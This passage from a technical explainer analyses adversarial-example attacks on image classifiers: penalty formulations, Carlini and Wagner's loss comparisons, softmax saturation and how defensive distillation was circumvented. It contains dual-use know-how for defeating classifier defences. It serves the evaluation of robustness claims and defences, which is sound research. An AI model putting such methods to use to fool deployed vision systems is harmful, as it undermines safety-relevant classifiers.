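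With the squared distance, the same reasoning gives a sufficient weight of 2d/τ. In the example with one competitor, τ = 2 and d = 2, so the two bounds are 0.5 and 2, which match the thresholds found above. Dolgopolik's theorem allows any norm, so the argument covers L1, L2 and L∞, but not L0, which jumps by 1 however little a pixel changes.

The last step applies a general theorem by Frank Clarke, which Burke uses as a starting point. If an objective can change only at a limited rate, adding a large enough multiple of the distance to the allowed set does not change the minimiser. *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach* (Li, Jiang and Jiang, 2026) gives a version that uses an error bound directly. This version requires the set of candidates to be closed, bounded and convex, as the box is.

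For smooth activation functions there is no such general guarantee. Suppose the margin were (s − 2)², which touches zero at s = 2 without becoming negative. Minimising s² + c·(s − 2)² gives s = 2c/(1 + c), which is below 2 for every finite c. This case is unusual because the target's logit ties with the largest other logit but never exceeds it. Standard theorems exclude it with a constraint qualification, which requires the margin to fall at a positive rate in some permitted direction from the solution. Under that condition, Han and Mangasarian, as well as Li and colleagues, show that the penalty is exact in a neighbourhood of the solution. The networks with two hidden layers that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST used sigmoid units, so only this local result is available for them.

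The argument for ReLU networks also does not give a usable value of c. It proves that τ is positive, but τ may be very small, and computing it for a large network would require examining the margin across the whole box.

### Local minima and ties

Exactness is a property of global minimisers, but gradient descent finds local ones. Suppose the margin is piecewise linear in s, falling from 4 at s = 0 to 0.1 at s = 1, rising to 1.1 at s = 2, and falling to 0 at s = 3. The minimum distance is then 3. With the squared distance and the hinge, the objective is 1 + 0.1c at s = 1 and 9 at s = 3, so the correct answer, s = 3, has the lower value only if c is above 80.

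Even then, a solver may not find it. For every c above about 0.51, the objective rises on both sides of s = 1, so a solver that starts at the original image and takes small steps stops there, where the other class still leads by 0.1. Increasing c only deepens this local minimum. Dolgopolik (2018) describes local minima outside the allowed set as a very important practical problem for penalty methods in general. For attacks on classifiers, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that penalty methods do not guarantee a solution that satisfies the original constraint. They note that mixed-integer programming can find the exact minimum, but only for small networks of certain types and for some distances.

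If a run reaches the target region, its result has a limited guarantee. Li and colleagues show that, whatever the weight, a local minimiser of the penalised problem that satisfies the constraint is also a local minimiser of the constrained problem. No adversarial example in its immediate neighbourhood is closer to the original input, but there may be a closer one elsewhere. The guarantee holds only if the solver has converged, which a fixed number of iterations does not ensure.

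For an exact penalty, every weight above the threshold gives the same global minimum distance, but gradient descent may reach only a local minimiser, where the distance can be larger. This explains why distances grew with c when Carlini and Wagner varied it for the hinge on MNIST, even though weights above 1 always produced an adversarial example. They attribute such behaviour to greedy early steps, in which a large c makes gradient descent follow the steepest fall in the loss without reducing the distance much. The choice of c therefore still matters in practice, and attacks either search for it or adjust it during the run, as the augmented Lagrangian method of Rony and colleagues does.

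Ties are a smaller difficulty. The exact solution has m = 0, so the target and its strongest competitor have equal logits, and the label depends on how the software breaks ties. Rounding can also leave the result on the wrong side of the boundary. Requiring a strict lead, as Rony and colleagues do, removes the ambiguity, but then no minimum exists. In the example with one competitor, s = 2.01 succeeds and so does the smaller s = 2.001, but there is no smallest successful distance.

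Requiring the target class to lead by a small fixed amount solves both problems. For a ReLU classifier Φ that chooses between two classes by the sign of its output, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) constructs adversarial examples with a perturbation of size (ε + |Φ(x)|) / ‖∇Φ(x)‖, where the small number ε carries the image past the boundary. The confidence κ in the margin loss serves the same purpose. Adding the constant κ to max(m, −κ) gives max(m + κ, 0), a hinge for the smaller region where the target leads by at least κ. The argument for exactness also applies to this region if the region contains a valid image. In the example, setting κ = 0.1 gives the solution s = 2.05 for every c ≥ 2.05.

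## Choosing the loss: the seven candidates of Carlini and Wagner

Gradient descent can fail to minimise a loss even if the loss has the right minimiser. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the same attack with seven losses and compared the results. They built their final attack on the hinge max(m, 0). With three losses built from softmax probabilities, the attack often found no adversarial example. The results for cross-entropy are harder to interpret, because two of the seven formulas can't be right as printed.

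### The seven formulas

In the formulas below, F_t is the target's probability, P is the largest probability among the other classes, and m is the logit margin. The function softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of max(u, 0) and equals log 2 at u = 0.

Two candidates use the logarithm of a probability:

- f1 = −loss_t + 1, where loss_t = −log F_t is the targeted cross-entropy;
- f5 = −log(2F_t − 2), the negative logarithm of a rescaled target probability.

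Three use the probabilities themselves:

- f2 = max(P − F_t, 0), the strongest rival's lead in probability, cut off at zero;
- f3 = softplus(P − F_t) − log 2, a smooth version of f2;
- f4 = max(0.5 − F_t, 0), the amount by which the target's probability falls short of one half.

The last two use logits:

- f6 = max(m, 0), the strongest rival's lead in logits, cut off at zero;
- f7 = softplus(m) − log 2, a smooth version of f6.

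The cat picture from earlier shows how the candidate losses behave. Its logits for cat, dog and truck are 10, 6 and 2, and a perturbation changes them to 7.9, 8.2 and 2.4. With "dog" as the target, a suitable loss is positive for the original image and zero or negative for the altered one.

| Loss, as printed | Original image (cat) | Altered image (dog) |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | −3.018 | 0.444 |
| f2 | 0.964 | 0 |
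| f3 | 0.594 | −0.072 |
| f4 | 0.482 | 0 |
| f5 | undefined | undefined |
| f6 | 4 | 0 |
| f7 | 3.325 | −0.139 |

The signs of f1 are reversed, and f5 is undefined for both images. The other five have the right signs here, but with more than two classes f4 can be positive even when the target class has the highest probability, because that probability can be below one half.

Carlini and Wagner added constants such as 1 and log 2 only to make each function equal zero in the right place. A constant has zero gradient, so it does not change the steps a solver takes for a given weight c.

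In the slides for their conference talk, Carlini and Wagner introduce the idea with a simpler loss, 1 − F_t. It has the same gradient as f4 while the target's probability is below one half. Since a softmax probability never reaches 1, this loss stays positive even after the attack has succeeded.

### How the losses performed

Carlini and Wagner tested every loss on 1,000 random instances. For each one, they used 20 steps of binary search to choose c, and for each c they ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. A single instance therefore took up to 200,000 iterations per loss. They also repeated the test with three ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1:

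- a change of variables, which writes each pixel as a function that can't leave the range;
- clipped gradient descent, which clips the image only when passing it to the loss;
- projected gradient descent, which clips the image itself after every step.

The final version of the paper reports targeted attacks on MNIST. With the change of variables, f6 always succeeded, and its perturbations were smaller than those of f1 for all three ways of choosing the target.

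| Mean L2 distance | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f6 | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| f1 | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| Excess of f1 over f6 | 27% | 25% | 29% |

The losses built from probabilities (f2, f3 and f4) succeeded in only 17% to 86% of cases. The distances in this test are well above those the finished attack achieved on MNIST, so the comparison is better evidence about how the losses rank than about how robust an MNIST network is.

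An earlier version of the paper contains a similar test in which any wrong label counted as a success. It used untargeted versions of the seven losses above, with the correct class s in place of the target. For example, f6 was max(Z_s − largest other logit, 0). The table gives the mean L2 distance for each loss, with the success rate in brackets.

| Loss | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
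|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2.03 (100%) | 1.71 (100%) | 1.75 (100%) |
| f2 | 1.34 (78%) | 1.18 (79%) | 1.14 (79%) |
| f3 | 1.33 (53%) | 1.23 (54%) | 1.25 (54%) |
| f4 | 1.58 (73%) | 1.40 (74%) | 1.43 (74%) |
| f5 | 1.11 (100%) | 1.18 (100%) | 1.22 (100%) |
| f6 | 1.11 (100%) | 1.16 (100%) | 1.27 (100%) |
| f7 | 1.13 (100%) | 1.18 (100%) | 1.14 (100%) |

Here too, f2, f3 and f4 were the only losses that ever failed. Of the others, f5, f6 and f7 were close together and f1 was clearly behind. The standard deviation for f6 and f7 with the change of variables was 0.38. Over 1,000 instances, this gives each mean a standard error of about 0.012, so the gap between 1.11 and 1.13 is too small to rank them, but 2.03 is much too far from 1.11 for chance to explain the difference.

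How the box constraint was handled mattered less than the choice of loss, but it could change the ranking of the losses. Under projected descent, f7 had a mean of 1.14 and f6 had 1.27. These figures are stronger evidence for preferring f5, f6 or f7 to the other losses than for preferring f6 in particular.

### Why averages flatter a loss that often fails

A failed attack has no distance, so the means include only successful attacks. This makes f2 look better than it is. Under projected descent, its mean of 1.14 equals f7's and is lower than f6's, even though f2 failed on 21% of the instances.

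The missing cases are probably not a random sample, since images far from the boundary are usually harder to attack. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at distance 1 for half the images and at distance 3 for the other half. A perfect search has a mean distance of 2. A poor search that returns 1.2 for every nearer image and fails on every farther one has a mean distance of 1.2 over its successes, although it did worse on every image.

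A fairer comparison could use only the images where the attacks with both losses succeeded, and report the success rates next to the result. Alternatively, it could count each failure as an infinite distance and use the median, which remains finite as long as more than half of the attacks succeed. In the example, the poor search would succeed on exactly half of the images, so its median would be unusable.

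### One weight for the whole path

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results of some losses to the fixed weight c. A single value of c can work for the whole run only if the sizes of the distance term's gradient and the loss term's gradient stay in roughly the same ratio.

Carlini and Wagner tracked how the loss changes along a straight line from an original image x to an adversarial example x′. The target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. When logits change linearly, a softmax probability follows a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat close to 0 and 1. The target's probability starts close to 0, so any loss built directly from it starts where the curve is nearly flat.

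The measured gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰, or roughly one millionth, at the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. If the objective uses the plain distance, a small step of length ε adds ε to the distance term and lowers the loss term by at most c × gradient × ε, so the step reduces the objective only if c is greater than 1 divided by the gradient. This requires a weight of about a million at the original image but only about 2 at the closest adversarial example.

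This agrees with the average weight of 10⁶ that the search found for f4. Once the image nears the boundary, a weight of this size is about half a million times larger than necessary, and gradient descent takes the greedy steps described earlier.

A constructed two-class example shows the effect numerically. Let the margin be m = 14 − 7s, where s is the distance moved, so the two logits are equal at s = 2. The target class's initial probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, close to 2⁻²⁰. The last three columns show how fast each loss falls as s increases.

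| s | Margin m | Target probability | f4 | Targeted cross-entropy | f6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000058 | 7.00 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.000028 | 0.00019 | 7.00 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.00091 | 0.0064 | 6.99 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.029 | 0.20 | 6.79 | 7 |
| just below 2 | just above 0 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 3.50 | 7 |
| 2.5 | −3.5 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

With the plain distance, the objective for f4 is s + c·max(0.5 − F_t, 0). Its global minimum is at s = 2 for every c above about 4, so f4 is an exact penalty here. But a solver that starts at s = 0 and takes small steps doesn't move until c reaches about 172,000. For f6, the penalty becomes exact and the solver starts to move at the same weight, c = 1/7.

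Squaring the distance only partly helps f4. The squared distance is flat at s = 0, so any positive weight lets the solver leave the original image, but it soon stops, at about s = 0.003 when c = 1,000. A weight of 8 is enough to put the global minimum at s = 2, while a solver taking small steps needs a weight of about 18,000 to reach it. With f6, the two thresholds are again equal, at 4/7.

This explains both problems with the probability losses. If c is too small, the image barely moves and the attack fails. A c large enough to start the movement is far too large for the rest of the path, so the perturbation may be larger than necessary.

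The evidence for linear logits is less exact than the example. A correlation of 0.9 allows noticeable curvature, and a solver need not follow the straight line between the two images. But the explanation doesn't depend on exact linearity, because the softmax causes the flat start. If the target's initial probability is one millionth, any loss based directly on that probability has a very small gradient there unless the logits change extremely fast.

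### The gradient of targeted cross-entropy

In their explanation, Carlini and Wagner switch between f4 and f1 and treat the two as similar. Their argument is sound for f4 but not for f1, the targeted cross-entropy, as the table suggests and a short calculation confirms.

Substituting the softmax into the definition of targeted cross-entropy gives

−log F_t = log(Σ_j exp(Z_j)) − Z_t

Differentiating the first term with respect to the logit Z_i gives exp(Z_i) / Σ_j exp(Z_j), which is just the probability F_i. The second term contributes −1 if i is the target and 0 otherwise. The gradient is therefore

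∂(−log F_t) / ∂Z_i = F_i − 1[i = t]

where 1[i = t] equals 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class.

The gradient's entry for the target is F_t − 1, which is close to −1 at the start, when F_t is close to 0. The entries for the other classes are their probabilities, which add up to 1 − F_t. The gradient is therefore nearly at full strength when the attack begins and fades only as the target's probability approaches 1.

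The same calculation for the probability itself gives

∂F_t / ∂Z_i = F_t × (1[i = t] − F_i)

When the target probability F_t is below one half, the gradient of f4 is therefore the gradient of targeted cross-entropy multiplied by F_t, which makes it very small when F_t is small. In the cat picture, "truck" has a probability of 0.00033, so with "truck" as the target, the gradient of f4 is about 3,000 times smaller than that of cross-entropy. Taking the logarithm of F_t removes this factor because it divides the gradient by F_t.

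The margin loss involves only two logits. While m is positive, its gradient is 1 for the strongest rival, −1 for the target and 0 for every other class. When κ = 0, the gradient becomes zero as soon as the target has the largest logit. The table compares the two gradients for the cat picture with "dog" as the target, with entries in the order cat, dog, truck.

| Logits | Targeted cross-entropy | Margin loss, κ = 0 |
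|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 2 | 0.982, −0.982, 0.000 | 1, −1, 0 |
| 7.9, 8.2, 2.4 | 0.425, −0.427, 0.002 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 6, 10, 2 | 0.018, −0.018, 0.000 | 0, 0, 0 |

At the original image, the two losses have almost the same gradient. They differ most around the boundary, where the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk by about half but still pushes the image further into the target class. Because of this continued push, cross-entropy isn't an exact penalty.

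Cross-entropy and the margin loss also differ when several rivals have similar logits. Suppose two rivals have logits of 6 and 5.9, and the target has 2. The cross-entropy gradient is 0.520 for the first rival, 0.470 for the second and −0.990 for the target, so a step pushes both rivals' logits down. The margin loss gradient is 1, 0 and −1. If a step lowers the first rival's logit by more than 0.1 relative to the second's, the second becomes the larger and the gradient switches to it. A solver may then alternate between the two.

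Neither behaviour is better in every case. Lowering several rivals together helps if all of them would otherwise keep the target from ranking first, but it adds unnecessary distance if some were never ahead of the target, as in the earlier three-class example.

The smooth loss f7 is a compromise between the two. Its gradient has the same two non-zero entries as that of f6, each multiplied by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The multiplier is 0.982 at a margin of 4, 0.5 at the boundary and 0.018 at a margin of −4. With two classes, f7 equals targeted cross-entropy minus log 2, but with more classes it leaves out every non-target logit except the largest.

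### Two formulas that can't be right as printed

The sign of f1 is wrong for a targeted attack. Since loss_t = −log F_t, the printed formula equals log F_t + 1, and minimising it drives the target's probability towards zero. A solver that did this could not succeed on every image, but the reported success rate for f1 is 100%, so the experiment must have used a different function.

The function f5 takes the logarithm of 2F_t − 2, which is never positive because the probability F_t is at most 1. Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so no solver could have minimised this function either.

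The untargeted formulas in the earlier version of the paper suggest how the errors arose. In that version, f1 is −loss_s + 1 and f5 is −log(2 − 2F_s), where s is the correct class. Both work for an untargeted attack, because minimising either one lowers the probability of the correct class. For the final version, Carlini and Wagner made the attack move towards a class t instead of away from s, which requires reversing the sign of the comparison in each loss. In f2, for instance, F_s − (largest other probability) became (largest other probability) − F_t.

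In f1, s became t but the minus sign stayed. In f5, reversing the two terms of 2 − 2F_s would give exactly the printed 2F_t − 2. The correct replacement is 2F_t, because the untargeted loss rewards a high probability of "any class other than s", which is 1 − F_s, and the targeted loss should reward F_t in the same way. This gives

f5 = −log(2F_t) = −log F_t − log 2

which is targeted cross-entropy minus a constant. It equals zero at a probability of one half, just as the untargeted version does. For the cat picture it is 3.325 at the original image and −0.137 at the altered one, almost the same as f7.

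This reading is an inference from the algebra and the earlier formulas, not a published correction, but the results are consistent with it. In the final version's targeted test, f5 came within 2% to 7% of f6, as would be plausible for targeted cross-entropy because the gradients are so similar before the attack succeeds.

### Was cross-entropy really the worst?

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst-performing loss and add that earlier work had recommended it most often. For the untargeted f1 in the earlier version, this is accurate if it means that f1 gave the largest distance among the losses that always succeeded. With the change of variables, the mean distance for f1 was 2.03, 83% more than the 1.11 for f6. The probability losses had lower success rates than f1.

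The gradient of the untargeted f1 explains why it produces long perturbations. The loss equals log F_s + 1, and its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is 1 − F_s. For the cat picture, this derivative is 0.018 at the original image, 0.575 after the altered image has become a "dog", and 0.982 when the logits reach 6, 10 and 2. It is therefore smallest at the start, where a large derivative would help the attack, and largest after the attack has succeeded.

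The loss also has no lower limit, because log F_s goes to minus infinity as F_s goes to zero. Carlini and Wagner point out that making the misclassification ever more certain can therefore offset a large increase in distance, so gradient descent finds "very strong, but very distant" examples. The spread of the results fits this explanation, since with clipped descent the standard deviation was 1.56 for f1 and 0.40 for f6.

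Untargeted f1 also fits the fixed-weight argument much better than targeted cross-entropy does. Its gradient is tiny at a confidently classified image and grows as the image approaches the boundary. The argument may have stayed in the paper when the attack became targeted, though this too is an inference.

Neither point applies to targeted cross-entropy, the loss that a targeted search in the style of Szegedy and colleagues would use. It starts with a strong gradient and can't fall below zero, since −log F_t is zero when the target's probability is 1. If f5 is targeted cross-entropy, it is among the three best losses in the final version's results, with perturbations only slightly longer than those of f6.

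This leaves the f1 results in the final version without a good explanation. Correcting the sign of f1 gives loss_t − 1, which differs from the corrected f5 only by a constant, so the two would have the same gradient everywhere. Runs with the same weight, starting point and solver settings would then take identical steps. Yet the reported distances for f1 are 25% to 29% above those for f6, while those for f5 are only 2% to 7% above.

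The constants could matter if the outer search judged a weight's success by the sign of the loss instead of the label. The corrected f1 reaches zero when the target's probability is 1/e ≈ 0.37, and the corrected f5 when it is 0.5. The test for f1 would then be less strict than the test for f5, which would tend to shorten f1's perturbations instead of lengthening them. The function that produced the f1 results may therefore differ from the printed formula in more than its sign.

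Failures in both versions of the experiment and a simple gradient calculation are strong reasons to avoid f2, f3 and f4. The case against targeted cross-entropy is much weaker on an ordinary network, where it may add a few per cent to the distance. The difference becomes far larger when the logits are so big that the computer rounds the softmax probabilities or their gradients to zero.

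## Saturated softmax outputs and the case of defensive distillation

A loss can also fail because computers store numbers with limited precision. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. When one logit is much larger than the others, the softmax probabilities come so close to 1 and 0 that they round to exactly those values. This saturation can leave an attack without a gradient even when an adversarial example is very close to the original input. In 2015, saturation made a defence called defensive distillation look almost unbreakable.

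### Two rounding thresholds

Suppose a network has two classes and the correct one leads by Δ logits. The softmax gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). In 32-bit floating point, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so adding less than 2⁻²⁴ to 1 leaves exactly 1. The computed probability is therefore exactly 1 once Δ exceeds 24 × ln 2 ≈ 16.6.

The other class's probability, about e^(−Δ), stays above zero at much larger leads, because floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near 0 than near 1. In 32-bit floating point, the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability becomes zero at a lead of about 103. Some hardware rounds the smallest positive numbers to zero for speed, which lowers the threshold to about 87.

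| Format | Lead at which the top probability rounds to 1 | Lead at which the other probability becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744 |

### Which losses fail

An untargeted attack usually maximises the cross-entropy of the correct class y. When that class's logit leads the others by about 17, its entry in the gradient, F_y − 1, becomes exactly zero. The other entries, F_i, stay tiny but positive until the lead reaches about 103. The whole gradient is then zero, and the attack can't update the input.

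Between 17 and 103, the gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the correct class's logit at a rate of 3 and a rival class's at a rate of 1. The attacker should darken the pixel, and the exact gradient, F_i × (1 − 3), has the right sign. Rounding removes the 3, leaving F_i × 1, so the attack brightens the pixel instead.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that rounding errors in the gradient cause attacks with cross-entropy to overestimate robustness. They measure the error relative to the true gradient, so it is 100% when the computed gradient rounds to zero. Their analysis assumes a fixed maximum error of 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers. This is reasonable for F_y − 1, which subtracts two numbers close to 1, but too pessimistic for the other entries, which keep their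 relative precision until they are almost zero.

With targeted cross-entropy, the accuracy of the computed gradient depends on how the code evaluates −log F_t. Code that works from the logits computes log(Σ_j exp(Z_j)) − Z_t, after subtracting the largest logit from all of them to prevent overflow. The result roughly equals the largest logit's lead over Z_t, and its gradient stays close to full strength however large that lead is.

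Code that computes the softmax before taking the logarithm can fail when a probability rounds to zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Backpropagation fails at a smaller lead, about 89, because it divides by F_t and the result exceeds the largest 32-bit number. Some programs avoid this by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, such as 10⁻⁷. With that minimum, the loss is constant at any lead above about 16, so its gradient is zero.

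The table shows the computed gradients in 32-bit arithmetic for two classes, with the leading class's entry first.

| Lead | Untargeted cross-entropy | Targeted, from logits | Targeted, log of softmax | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.018, 0.018 | 0.982, −0.982 | 0.982, −0.982 | 1, −1 |
| 20 | 0, 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 110 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | undefined | 1, −1 |

The margin loss doesn't use the softmax, so saturation doesn't affect it. But saturation can make the gradients of the probability losses f2, f3 and f4, which are already weak on ordinary networks, vanish completely.

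### Defensive distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it into a defence in which both networks have the same design. The method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit before taking exponentials:

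F(x)_i = exp(Z(x)_i / T) / Σ_j exp(Z(x)_j / T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. For the cat picture with logits 10, 6 and 2, they are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003 at T = 1, but 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 at T = 10. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as new "soft" labels.
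3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Soft labels contain more information than ordinary ones. An untidy 7 might be labelled 60% "7" and 40% "1", and training on such labels discourages the second network from being overconfident. Papernot and colleagues also pointed out that the softmax's derivatives include a factor of 1/T, so a high temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the pixels. They expected this lower sensitivity to remain after step 4, because the network's weights stay the same, but acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

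Step 4 has the opposite effect on the logits that reach the softmax. During training, the network has to make Z/T large enough to fit the labels, so Z becomes about T times larger. If the cat picture has values of 10, 6 and 2 after division by 100, its logits are 1,000, 600 and 200. At T = 1 the largest logit leads by 400, and the probabilities of both wrong classes round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits had a mean L1 norm of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at T = 100.

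Returning the temperature to 1 only rescales the logits, so it can't make the network more robust. Any real improvement would have to come from the first three steps.

### The evidence for the defence

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It uses gradients to pick the pixels that most favour the target class, sets them to an extreme value, and repeats. The attack failed if it had not reached the target class after changing 112 input values. They made 900 attempts on each network, trying to get each of 100 images classified as each of the nine wrong classes.

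| Temperature | Success on MNIST | Success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| no distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, so the defence seemed to cost almost nothing. But several other results in the paper now look like signs of saturation:

- **Gradients:** At T = 100, the mean gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother model. However, they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, where numbers below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ lose precision and then become zero.
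- **Confidence:** The CIFAR-10 network distilled at T = 20 had an accuracy of 81.39%. Its average confidence was 81.06%, with misclassified images counted as zero, so its confidence in correct answers averaged more than 99%.
- **Robustness:** The average share of pixels that the attack had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. The attack's limit of 112 pixels is 14.3% of the image, so the higher figure probably reflects mostly where the attack stopped.

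Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but argued that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence.

### How the defence failed

One way to exploit it was to divide the logits by T again before computing gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used F′(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T), which gives every image the same label as the deployed network but doesn't saturate. They also simplified how JSMA scores pixels and let it choose one pixel at a time instead of two. On MNIST at T = 100, the modified attack reached the target class in 96.4% of cases and changed 36.4 pixels on average (reported as 4.7% of the image). Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded in 86% of cases and changed 45 pixels. They caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted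 the attack to distilled networks.

Switching from softmax outputs to logits would not have been enough on its own. The logit version of JSMA penalises a pixel for raising any non-target logit, even if that class has no chance of being predicted. For example, it rejects a pixel that raises the target logit by 10 but also raises such a class's logit from −40 to −20. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes larger. The margin loss avoids the problem because such classes do not affect it.

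In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS also made no progress on distilled networks when it used the cross-entropy of Szegedy and colleagues. L-BFGS worked with a logit loss, and they suggest dividing the logits by T as another fix. They attribute the failure to the loss function, but the gradients above suggest the problem was how the program computed it. A targeted search with cross-entropy computed directly from the logits should also have worked.

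Large logits make targeted cross-entropy more like the margin loss. With two classes and κ = 0, the two losses differ by at most log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is negligible when margins are in the hundreds.

### Did distillation add anything?

Carlini and Wagner's own L0, L2 and L∞ attacks succeeded on every image they tried against networks distilled at T = 100. The table compares the mean distances for ordinary and distilled networks, with random targets unless stated otherwise.

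| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, easiest target | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L2, hardest target | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value", and that their L0 and L2 attacks did slightly worse and their L∞ attack about the same. This fairly describes the L0 results and the L∞ results on MNIST. It doesn't fit the L2 and L∞ results on CIFAR-10, where the average distances rose by 82% and 77% respectively. Even on MNIST, the average L2 distance rose by 25%.

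The conclusion is more convincing as a statement about security. An L2 distance of 0.60 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of about 0.011 per colour value, or less than three of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The attack still always succeeded, and such a small change would be hard to see.

Some of the increase in distance may not reflect greater robustness. Logits 100 times larger require a penalty weight c about 100 times smaller, so a search designed for ordinary networks may have been less precise on distilled networks. Two networks trained separately can also differ by chance.

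Carlini and Wagner also trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 to test whether the temperature mattered. JSMA's success again fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but the correlation between temperature and the mean distance found by their L2 attack was only −0.05. This is strong evidence that high temperatures stopped the older attack without moving the adversarial examples further away. The test doesn't explain the gap between ordinary and distilled networks, because every network in it was distilled. Carlini and Wagner report no such test on CIFAR-10.

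### An unexplained exception

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount ε in a single step, using only the sign of the gradient. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reports that with ε = 0.3 the method fooled an ordinary MNIST network in 88.03% of cases and a network distilled at T = 100 in fewer than 1.5%. Saturation could explain this difference, because the method has no sign to use when the gradient is zero.

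Dividing the logits by T should then have restored the attack, but Carlini and Wagner say that the defence remained effective and that they could not explain why. The attack takes only one step, so it can't correct a poor direction, but this doesn't explain why distillation should make the direction worse.

The exception doesn't show that the distilled network was robust. On Carlini and Wagner's own distilled MNIST network, their L∞ attack needed an average change of 0.14 for the easiest target and 0.25 for the hardest. Most images therefore probably had adversarial examples well within the 0.3 limit, and the single step missed them.

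### Masked gradients

A 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, notes that defensive distillation can count as gradient masking, a term for any defence that deprives an attacker of useful gradients without necessarily removing the adversarial examples. According to the survey, Papernot and colleagues later extended their method to deal with its numerical instabilities.

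Athalye and colleagues examined how common masking was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on it. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Numerical instability is one of the causes they list, along with operations that have no derivative, randomness, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They describe five warning signs:

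- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's gradients, does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no distortion limit succeeds in fewer than 100% of cases.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger distortion limit doesn't increase the success rate.

Saturation need not make single-step attacks outperform iterative ones, which is one sign of gradient masking, because a zero gradient stops both. Two other signs are more informative here: unbounded attacks fail to reach 100% success, and raising the distortion limit does not raise the success rate. An attack with no gradient remains stuck however large the limit is. Distilled networks also showed a version of another sign, black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones, since high-confidence adversarial examples made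 for an ordinary network fooled them too.

The margin loss fixes gradient masking only when the masking arises in the softmax. *Keep It Real* (2025) evaluates defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients. To break that defence with a gradient-based attack, an attacker has to replace the misleading gradients of the compression step, whichever loss the attack uses.

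### The same fault in later evaluations

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist adversarial examples. One model with unusually large logits kept 19.12% accuracy when the attack used untargeted cross-entropy, but only 0.10% when the same attack used the margin loss. But for the 15 models whose outputs and gradients looked normal, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss changed accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points.

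Two recent papers on training methods report results that raise the same suspicion:

- *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) credits high training temperatures with resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack. It links this partly to a weaker loss gradient on correctly classified images. Saturation also weakens that gradient, so resistance to PGD alone doesn't show that adversarial examples have moved further away.
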